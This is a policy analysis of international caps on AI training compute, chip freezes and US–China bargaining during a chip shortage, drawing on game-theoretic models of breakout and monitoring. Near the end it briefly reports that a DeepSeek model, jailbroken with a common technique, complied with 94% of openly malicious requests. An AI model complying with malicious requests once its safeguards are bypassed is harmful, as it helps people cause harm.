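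Published proposals would cap training runs at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has the lowest ceiling, and Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* has the highest. China could probably reach even the highest, so the proposed ceilings would mostly constrain the United States. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, a government project that pooled American compute could manage a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 200 times the highest proposed ceiling. That projection relied on continued chip production. If production stopped, the leading state in the example could still complete such a run in about 21 months by using all 9 million chips, while the trailing state would need nearly sixteen years.

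### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They set the limits low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would make it illegal to repeat either run.

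The draft also covers chips that already exist. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for them using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Owners would have to move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside these facilities. A cluster of 16 would take 18 days to reach the approval threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold, so small unmonitored clusters would not be much of a loophole.

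Owners could keep running today's models inside the monitored facilities. Consolidation changes where the chips are and who can inspect them, but not the ratio of chips between the two states. Scher and colleagues say they focus on preventing training, and that controls on inference would need more invasive measures. With the figures in the first table, their draft would therefore set a low ceiling on training and almost entirely pause frontier research, while the leading state kept its nine-to-one lead in deployment.

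The draft's effect after a shortage is less clear. It is meant to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. During that time the coalition would track new chips into monitored sites, and a trailing state could in principle build up its stock. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, lists caps on chip production among the draft's measures. If governments used those caps to stop production of new chips, the agreement would freeze chip holdings long after the shortage ended.

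Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would give up its lead in future models because it could no longer use its larger clusters to train them. It would keep much more of its lead in existing models, which American companies could continue to use.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland, Dean and Larsen belong, has proposed a less restrictive agreement called Plan A. In the group's *AI 2040*, the United States and China use this deal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A's first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency".

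In the scenario, both countries first declare their compute and the whole world pauses new training runs, with the pause probably enforced by verifying that chips are doing only inference. When training resumes after long negotiations, companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, though they keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) private. Governments slow the improvement of algorithms and let most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see more easily. New data centres are built in third countries where the rival could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, on the theory that each owner would destroy its chips before letting the other side have them.

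The opening pause, like any full pause, preserves the lead in deployment. The later stage should erode the American lead in research, because Chinese companies could read every American algorithm. But it would make compute more important, since whoever received more of the new chips could train larger models. How the two countries would divide the chips is uncertain. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A details how to make compute visible but has no actual decision procedures. If so, the two countries would still have to bargain over the division of chips, which would do most to determine whether the lead survived.

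A halt in chip production would also remove the main way AI is supposed to improve under Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the planned growth in total compute at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It describes this growth as a danger because AI development could go far faster than before if the deal broke down. With no new chips and only slow improvement in algorithms, Plan A would be close to a full pause until production resumed.

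"Plan A*", a variant that one contributor to the project describes alongside the scenario, fits a shortage better. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, which the contributor thinks would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A shortage would impose this restriction without any agreement, so the states would only have to decide how long to keep it. Each additional year would extend the leading state's advantage in hardware.

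### Models already trained

An equal ceiling applies only to new training runs, so companies keep the models they trained before it took effect. Many large ones already exist. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026.

Lower ceilings do more to equalise future training runs, but they also do more to protect the advantage of models already trained. A Chinese developer can lawfully train a model on the scale of most existing American ones if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, but not if it is 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the lower limit, an American company can still sell the larger model it has already trained.

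Better algorithms would eventually erode that protection. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models after a little over four years. But their draft also restricts research into better algorithms in order to stop this trend. If the restriction worked, China could not catch up with the older American models through lawful training, so a rule that applies equally to both states would favour the one that trained its models first.

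A state could get around this by copying a model's weights or by training on its outputs. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can steal weights or algorithms, and notes that the leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state. Training on another model's outputs, or distillation, needs little compute. Developers can distill DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This is less than a tenth of even the approval threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, so a ceiling on FLOP alone would not stop distillation.

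### Experiments and deployment

Parrack's analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, is the most direct attempt to work out what the United States would keep if it slowed down. Parrack treats slowing down as a cap on research compute while deployment continues, and assumes it is a good idea on safety grounds.

The main calculation uses the equal research budget from the first table and gives the same result, 17 to 1. The United States could also use twice as many chips as China for research. In the example, it would then have 8 million chips left, sixteen times as many as China, and could use some of them for safety and for protecting its laboratories against espionage.

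The figure of 17 depends on how negotiators count Chinese compute. If China spends half its compute on research and the United States spends the same amount, the ratio left for deployment is double the original ratio, minus one. Counting rented chips gives a US lead of 5 to 1, which would widen to 9 to 1 in deployment. Excluding both smuggled and rented chips gives a lead of 12 to 1, which would widen to 23 to 1.

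It also matters who does the matching. Parrack writes that each American frontier laboratory could match China's research with a small fraction of its own compute. This is true if each laboratory has to match only one Chinese counterpart. If an American laboratory had 3.5 times the compute of a rival that spent half its chips on research, it could match that research with a seventh of its own compute. But the fraction is much larger if China pools its chips, which is the first objection Parrack considers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had about 1.8 million, including smuggled chips. A single Chinese project with half of that total would have 900,000, and OpenAI would need more than half its compute to match it. If five American companies each matched such a project, the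 ratio of American to Chinese compute left for deployment would be 13 to 1 instead of 17 to 1.

Pooling compute in one national cluster helps the trailing state more under a ceiling than in an open race. In a race, the compute needed for a frontier run keeps rising, so a cluster that is large enough this year may be too small next year. A ceiling stops that rise, so a cluster that is large enough stays large enough.

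Parrack's second objection is that export controls could fail. If the trailing state tripled its stock to 3 million chips and the same matching took place, the leading state's advantage in deployment would fall from 17:1 to 5:1. The trailing state could not get these chips from new production during a complete halt, but owners could still sell or rent out existing chips. The remaining objection is that the United States might slow down too much and accidentally lose its lead. That risk is serious when one state slows down alone, but much less serious under an agreement that binds both.

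The estimate that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the research speed is also uncertain. It roughly follows a square-root rule, in which four times the compute doubles the speed. The AI Futures Project uses a steeper conversion for the period when AI systems do most of the research. In Forethought's account, each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, so 3.5 times the compute would give 2.4 times the speed. If each country ran its research as one project, a nine-to-one national lead in compute would make the leader's research about 3.1 times as fast by the first estimate and 4.6 times as fast by Forethought's. A ceiling that did not restrict experiments would therefore leave the leader a substantial research advantage in either case, and the advantage would probably grow as AI systems took over more of the work.

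Parrack's argument about deployment is stronger, and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* makes the same one. Still, nine times the compute does not necessarily mean nine times the useful work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that scale also lets the United States sell AI services abroad and reinvest its gains from greater efficiency.

These comparisons describe what the United States could do with its chips, many of which are now used for other things. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers, all American, used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. American data centres also serve customers worldwide. A government that wanted nine times as many AI workers for its own economy and armed forces would have to take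 a lot of compute from existing users.

More compute in deployment can also improve each answer, and developers increasingly use it this way, running a finished model for longer on a problem. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this shift from training to inference could profoundly affect governance, depending on whether companies use the extra compute to serve users or to train further models. If they use it to serve users, a limit on training runs does not restrict it. Two states with equally good models could then get unequal results because one had enough compute to run its models for longer.

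### Better algorithms on the same chips

When no new chips arrive, better algorithms become the main way to improve AI. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training for everyone leaves a nine-to-one lead unchanged. That ratio changes only if one side discovers better algorithms first or gets more use out of them.

The state with more chips has an advantage in discovering better methods because it can run more experiments. Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not keep up through better software. Some innovations, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), also save proportionally more compute in larger runs, which gives the leading state a second advantage. A low ceiling would weaken this second advantage, because nobody could train at the scale where such innovations help most, but it would not reduce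 the number of experiments the leading state could run.

Copying favours the trailing state. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other laboratories released their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because a copier needs perhaps three months to train its own version and the leader advances in the meantime. Under an equal ceiling, the leader could not advance by training a larger model, so that delay would matter less.

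Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising route for developers with little compute, and tentatively estimates that it makes them several times more efficient. Distillation preserves some skills better than others. A model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled from R1 came close to R1 on a mathematics test (92.8% against 97.3%) but scored much lower on a test of graduate-level science (49.1% against 71.5%). The leading state could also limit distillation by withholding its best models. A full pause makes distillation less valuable over time, because there are no new models to distill.

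Without a ceiling or a publication rule, better algorithms would probably widen the gap on fixed hardware, or at best leave it unchanged. The leading state would run more experiments and, as Epoch AI points out, could also use more copies of better models for research. With a low ceiling and compulsory publication of the kind in Plan A, better algorithms would probably narrow the gap, because both states could use the same methods at the same scale and the leading state would gain little from finding them first.

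Older capabilities would spread in either case. CNAS estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, counting improvements in both algorithms and hardware. Threefold yearly gains from algorithms alone would compound to about 240-fold over the same period. A halt in chip production would therefore slow the spread of today's capabilities to states with few chips, but most of that spread could continue.

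A training run of the same size produces a more capable model each year, so governments would face pressure to lower any fixed ceiling. To hold capability steady against a threefold annual gain in efficiency, they would have to divide the ceiling by three every year. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to about 10²⁶ after two years, and Horinger could then reach it in 40 days instead of 357. The trailing state's disadvantage in run size would largely disappear, even if it received no more chips.

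However, lower ceilings are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden clusters are the first problem to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site of that size would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the ceiling started at that level and was cut threefold each year, after four years the same site could exceed it in about five weeks.

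## When would a trailing state do better by refusing?

A government deciding whether to sign compares the agreement with what it can expect if it refuses (its outside option). Equal terms are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make an agreement worth signing.

The value of that option depends on the kind of shortage. Of the three described earlier, only a stoppage confined to Taiwan would let the trailing state narrow the gap in chips by refusing a freeze. In a complete halt, the gap would stay the same whether or not it refused. If only the trailing state's supply stopped, refusing would let the gap widen.

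Besides its access to chips, a trailing state must consider the costs and dangers of a race and how the leading state would respond to a refusal. It might even refuse a deal that would leave it better off than no deal, because it hopes for a better offer. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the strategist Thomas Schelling with identifying this trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperating and each side's wish for the best terms.

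### Absolute and relative gains

A state that cares about relative gains may refuse a deal that makes it better off if its rival gains more. Suppose refusing is worth 10 to the leading state and 4 to the trailing state, and a deal is worth 16 and 6. Signing then gains the leading state 6 and the trailing state 2. If the trailing state cares only about absolute gains, it signs. If it subtracts a fraction k of its rival's gain from its own, the deal is worth 2 − 6k to it relative to refusing, so it refuses whenever k is above one third.

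Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced this concern to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier work had treated it as a preference. On this view, k is high when a rival could later use its extra gain for coercion, and low otherwise. Beijing might not worry much about an American advantage in commercial chatbots, but it would worry if the American armed forces had nine times as many AI workers.

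The number of states involved also matters. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. In a published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the argument they were supposed to test, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Even if Snidal was right, a training limit would be mainly a bargain between two states, the case where relative gains obstruct cooperation most.

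### Equal terms and terms that preserve the lead

Two recent models of AI agreements lead to opposite conclusions about which state is more likely to refuse. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the leader is more likely to refuse because it has a better chance of winning a race outside the agreement. But even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join if a race is dangerous enough, and a trailing state could offer concessions to persuade it.

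In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the trailing state is harder to persuade. A state that could race while its rival pauses will hold back only if the harm from an AI catastrophe, H, is large enough. If winning is worth 1, the condition is:

H ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᵇ) × L − 1

W is how bad it is to lose the race, s is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, and b is the boost from racing while the rival pauses. L is the state's chance of losing if both behave the same way. Suppose W = 2, s = 0.8, b is set so that the middle term is 0.5, and the leader would win 80% of the time. The leader's L is then 0.2, so it will pause however small the harm from a catastrophe. The trailing state's L is 0.8, so it will pause only if a catastrophe is at least three times as bad as winning is good.

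The two models reach different conclusions because they assume different terms. The 2025 paper assumes "a very equal agreement", while the 2026 model assumes a pause that leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged. The leader has a reason to refuse equal terms, and the trailing state has a reason to refuse terms that preserve the lead, as a freeze on holdings clearly would.

### States that expect to rise or fall

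A state's outside option can also change over time. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers two states that share a stream of benefits. Either can use force to secure a share, but force destroys part of the stream. Neither can bind itself to a future division. A state that is about to grow stronger would like to buy off its rival, but the rival knows that the stronger state will want to renege later. If state 1 is the one rising, bargaining breaks down when:

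δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M is what each state could secure by force at a given time, B is the value of the whole stream of benefits, and δ discounts the next period. The left side measures how far power is about to shift, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In a simple version with patient states, fighting destroys a fraction f of the benefits and the rising state's chance of victory grows by Δ. Bargaining fails if Δ(1 − f) is greater than f. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, bargaining fails when the rising state's chance of victory grows by more than 25 percentage points.

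Refusing a training limit is far less drastic than going to war, but the same reasoning suggests which state would be in a hurry to agree. If Taiwan's production stopped, China would be catching up with the United States and could wait, while the United States would want a freeze before the gap closed. If only China's supply stopped, China would want to sign early, but would have to worry about whether the United States would keep its word once its lead had grown.

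A shortage also removes one reason to doubt that such shifts happen. Powell concedes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the condition seems to need a very large shift, and that states can often offset a shock by spending more on arms. In a halt, a declining leader could not offset a shock by simply buying more accelerators.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that models like Powell's predict that rising states will avoid war, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they fought the Second World War. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not reassure its rival by giving up some of its future power, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. A Chinese promise to stop adding chips would be such a concession. Beijing would have little reason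 to make it unless the United States could respond to a refusal with something worse, such as cutting off the equipment that Chinese chip factories still buy abroad.

A state can also expect to trail now and catch up later. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China is working to match American chip production, which it expects to take ten years, and meanwhile tries to keep its AI models only one or two years behind America's. A ten-year freeze would last for the whole period in which China planned to catch up.

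### Gan's model of an agreement

Gan's model, whose catch-up times appeared earlier, goes furthest in working out when both states would sign and comply. Each government either pauses or attempts a breakout, meaning a secret advance beyond the limit. The rival then has a response window, the time in which it can still answer before it loses its position. For each state there are four possible outcomes:

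| Outcome for one state | Payoff | Value in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer | T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both race | R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S = (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

Y is the value of surviving, and Z is the extra value of controlling the outcome. The state's share of control in a race is χ. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither state advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Development reduces the state's payoff by c, and pausing reduces it by d.

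Gan sets Y to 1, Z to 4 and χ to one half, with catastrophe risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and costs of 0.8 and 0.2. Gan chose these inputs rather than estimating them, and says no evidence guides the values of Y and Z. They produce a prisoner's dilemma in which both states prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by breaking out while the other paused.

Monitoring has to remove that temptation. Suppose that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. They catch the breakout in time with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. If they do, the two states race and the cheat gets R. Otherwise it gets T. Complying pays at least as well as this gamble if:

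m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

In the baseline, ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs 0.032 findings a month, which would catch only about 32% of breakouts in time. This is enough to deter because a cheat would lose far more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding. But an attempted breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time, so a government that wanted security as well as deterrence would need more monitoring.

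Monitoring also has a price, η, for each unit of m. No state will pay more than it gains from cooperating, so:

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

With η set to 27, the most that either state will pay for is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. Putting the two conditions together gives the shortest response window at which an agreement can work:

w ≥ ηξ ÷ (C − R) = 27 × 0.383 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.89 months

In Gan's scenario, the response window is the time the trailing state needs to catch up, which shrinks as compute grows. It falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the agreement is supportable.

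That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both states also commit to the same safety research, the date becomes month 25.5. Gan also tests the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

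Another assumption of the model is that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In Gan's calibration, a trailing state that broke out on the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A trailing state would gain from such a breakout only if it could use its temporary lead before losing it.

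### Unequal stakes

A leading state with nine times the compute would probably expect more than half of the control in a race. Suppose it expects 60%. The trailing state's share is then 40%, and its payoffs become:

C = 0.9 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.14

R = 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.76

Its gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.38. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2, so the temptation grows from 0.383 to 0.570. The response window it needs rises to 27 × 0.570 ÷ 1.38, or 11.15 months, and the last supportable date falls to month 2.9.

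| Leading state's share of control in a race | Trailing state's gain from cooperating | Response window needed | Last supportable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.56 | 5.39 months | Month 25.7 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| 55% | 1.44 | 8.94 months | Month 10.8 |
| 60% | 1.38 | 11.15 months | Month 2.9 |

The trailing state would lose less in a catastrophe than the leading state and has more to gain by cheating. At 60%, it still prefers a joint pause to a race by a wide margin. The agreement fails early because the burden of deterring the trailing state from cheating quickly exceeds what that state gains by taking part.

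These figures don't carry over directly to a very weak trailing state. With Gan's inputs, a state that expects less than a third of the control would rather sit out than race, even if its rival were advancing, so its threat to refuse and race would be a bluff. If control followed compute exactly, a state outmatched nine to one in compute would be well below that line. China's models are only months behind, so its share of control could be much larger than its share of chips, but nobody knows how much larger.

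### What a halt in production would change

Gan finds that faster compute growth makes the agreement end sooner. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last supportable date would be month 10.9. A halt in chip production would slow compute growth instead. The figures that follow for that case are inferences from Gan's equations.

With no compute growth, the catch-up time stays at about 15 months throughout the pause, which is more than the 11.15 months needed when the leader expects 60% of the control. An agreement that would fail in its third month at today's growth rate could last as long as compute growth remained halted.

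But these payoffs leave out the lock-in objection, which is that a trailing state could sometimes improve its position by refusing. Gan gives each state the same share of control, χ, whether it cooperates or races, so refusing can never improve a trailing state's position.

We now include the objection by assuming that the trailing state expects 40% of the control in a race and a smaller share under a freeze. If monitoring were free and worked perfectly, the trailing state would accept a freeze that left it with as little as about 2%, because a race is four times as likely to end in catastrophe. But with monitoring at its baseline cost and a 15-month window, it would need about 36%. A smaller share makes cheating more tempting, so more monitoring is necessary, and it leaves the trailing state with less to cover the cost of that monitoring.

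The trailing state could therefore gain about four percentage points of control from a freeze before the agreement failed. If all production stopped, that might be enough to make accepting worthwhile, since refusing would bring it no extra chips. In the Taiwan shortage, it probably would not be enough. After three years, the trailing state would have about 19% of the two states' chips if it refused and 10% if it accepted. If having nine points less of the chips lowered its share of control by even half as many points, it would do better to refuse.

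A freeze on holdings makes the agreement more durable but less attractive to join. In the Taiwan case, the gain in durability is small. If the two states capped training but let China keep building chips at the rates in the earlier example, China's catch-up time would fall from about 14.6 months to 13.3 over three years, still above the 11.15 needed. China would keep the growth it could have had by refusing, and the United States would be no worse off in hardware than without an agreement, because the gap would close either way. If the United States insisted on a freeze as well, it would risk losing the training cap to gain a slightly longer response window.

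### The risk of being inspected

Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, but a government may worry much more about what inspectors would learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal is possible only if inspectors can see enough to catch cheating without learning so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. If they can't, there is no deal, even when disarming would save both sides a lot.

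Without this conflict, Coe and Vaynman show, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could simply look everywhere. Their historical evidence comes from three settings that together account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had no weapons of mass destruction left to hide by 2003. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.
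- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where the risk seemed mild.

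Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse for a closed state and where the inspected sites hold other secrets. Both conditions would put China at a disadvantage. An honest count of its accelerators would reveal which were smuggled and perhaps how they arrived, which would help the United States stop the next shipment. It would also show a rival where China's most valuable data centres are. The United States would face similar risks, but more of its compute is already public knowledge because large listed companies own it.

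How much inspectors need to see depends on the limit. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this theory to superintelligence and argues that states could keep the exposure small, for example by housing the largest training clusters away from the chips that run military AI. It is pessimistic about arms control for AI in general because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. By this reasoning, a ceiling on large training runs is easier to accept than a freeze on all chip holdings, because inspectors would have to count the military's chips to verify a freeze. A trailing state that already disliked the freeze's effect on the balance would then have a second reason to refuse it.

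With this risk added to Gan's model, the trailing state could bear a monitoring cost only about a third above the baseline if the leader expects 60% of the control and production has stopped. At any higher cost, it would reject all monitoring strong enough to deter it.

### Does China expect to fall behind?

Plan A, the US–China agreement described earlier, depends on China wanting a deal to avoid losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes this. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. The American lead might shrink or be too short to bring dominance, and even if it were long enough, Beijing might not see the danger. The critic therefore doubts that a rising and confident power would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid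 a defeat it does not expect.

One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project conceded that this would seriously weaken the argument that China would want a deal. But the author replied that if China were catching up, the United States would be more interested in one, since "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". The critic accepted the point.

The reply works if the two governments agree about who is falling behind. If each expects to win, both may refuse, and each has grounds for confidence. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion on AI over three years. A Chinese official who thinks that factories,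 robots and cheap power will decide the contest could accept those figures and still expect China to do well.

If chip production stopped completely, neither government could expect next year's chips to change the balance, and China would have to expect the United States to keep running more experiments on its larger stock. That should make a limit on research more attractive to Beijing than it is today. A shortage confined to Taiwan would make a limit less attractive, because Huawei would still be producing chips and Beijing would have a reason to wait.

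Better forecasts might not be enough to persuade China to join an agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks of advanced AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to stronger ones under international inspection. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to them like containment, and the concessions that would attract them, such as access to American algorithms, are the ones Washington is least likely to make. Friedman adds that verification cannot make a deal work if one side finds its distribution of benefits unacceptable.

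That last point is correct, but an unequal deal can still be acceptable. In Gan's example, the state with 40% of the control still gains 1.38 from a joint pause, and more than half of that gain comes from a lower risk of catastrophe. If Beijing thought that risk was negligible, the gain would shrink to the 0.6 saved on development, and even a small loss of position could outweigh it. So China's willingness to accept second place under a freeze depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think the race is.

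## What have governments said about limits that favour the leader?

In public, the leading state has opposed a limit more bluntly than the trailing state, although the lock-in objection implies that the trailing state would be the one to refuse. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in talks with China on AI, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think-tank report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that this refusal was conditional. If China agreed to slow down, Bessent's reason would disappear, although the American position might not change.

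Neither government has said publicly whether it would accept a limit that locked in the American lead. Their statements on related subjects are some evidence of what they would accept, but a government hoping for better terms has good reason to sound unwilling.

### American objections to limits

President Trump has objected to limits more broadly than Bessent has. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, relaying Bloomberg). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for discussing serious incidents. It was not clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue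 amid AI tensions*, 2026).

In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not let anyone stifle the technology, according to the White House pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposes "globalist" regulation instead. Somebody probably misheard, since the two words sound alike in English. "Globalist" would refer to international agreements, while "robust" would cover strong domestic laws as well. A treaty capping training runs would be hard to reconcile with either version.

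American commentators have given fuller reasons. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the United States accepted binding limits, other countries would use them to catch up or race ahead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that China wants limits because it is behind in both models and hardware, and so would gain if everyone else slowed down, and because it intends to cheat.

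This is the reverse of the lock-in objection, because here the trailing state benefits. Both objections can be right, since they apply to different kinds of limits. An equal ceiling on training runs prevents the leader from using much of the capacity of its larger clusters, whereas a freeze on compute holdings protects its lead.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that arms control does not suit a general-purpose technology. Inspectors can count missiles. But a single AI model can do legal work, compose phishing emails and help with protein design all on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They conclude that nobody can put a ceiling on computing time, model weights or talent. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.)

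The argument works well against rules on how people use finished models, but less well against a cap on large training runs, because inspectors would monitor chips and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to impose strict controls on hardware, cloud access and even chips already in circulation, and that policy would also depend on being able to track compute.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

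A rival that suspects the motive for limits can cite Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the source of the earlier remark about locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper gives the view of a company that would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind. It does not propose a training limit, but it is relevant here because it discusses the timing of cooperation.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large lead in capability. It also calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The United States then uses this lead to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. A Chinese negotiator could fairly read this as a plan to widen the gap first and negotiate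 afterwards, when the baseline would be worst for China.

Anthropic also makes the safety argument that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough precautions, and governments would hesitate to demand them. It adds that Chinese developers take less care than American ones. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

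In Gan's model, from the previous section, a leader with a longer response window can pause more safely, which supports part of this reasoning. But in that model a weaker trailing state is also harder to keep in an agreement.

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress in September, he attached a similar condition. In an essay published the same day, he urged the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

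*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, lays out the argument that if AI systems that build their own successors are dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if something slows China too. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. A freeze agreed after that would lock in the larger gap.

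### China's conditions and replies

China's government has objected to technological dominance for years. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed technological monopolies that create barriers for others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He presented an action plan on global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has since launched.

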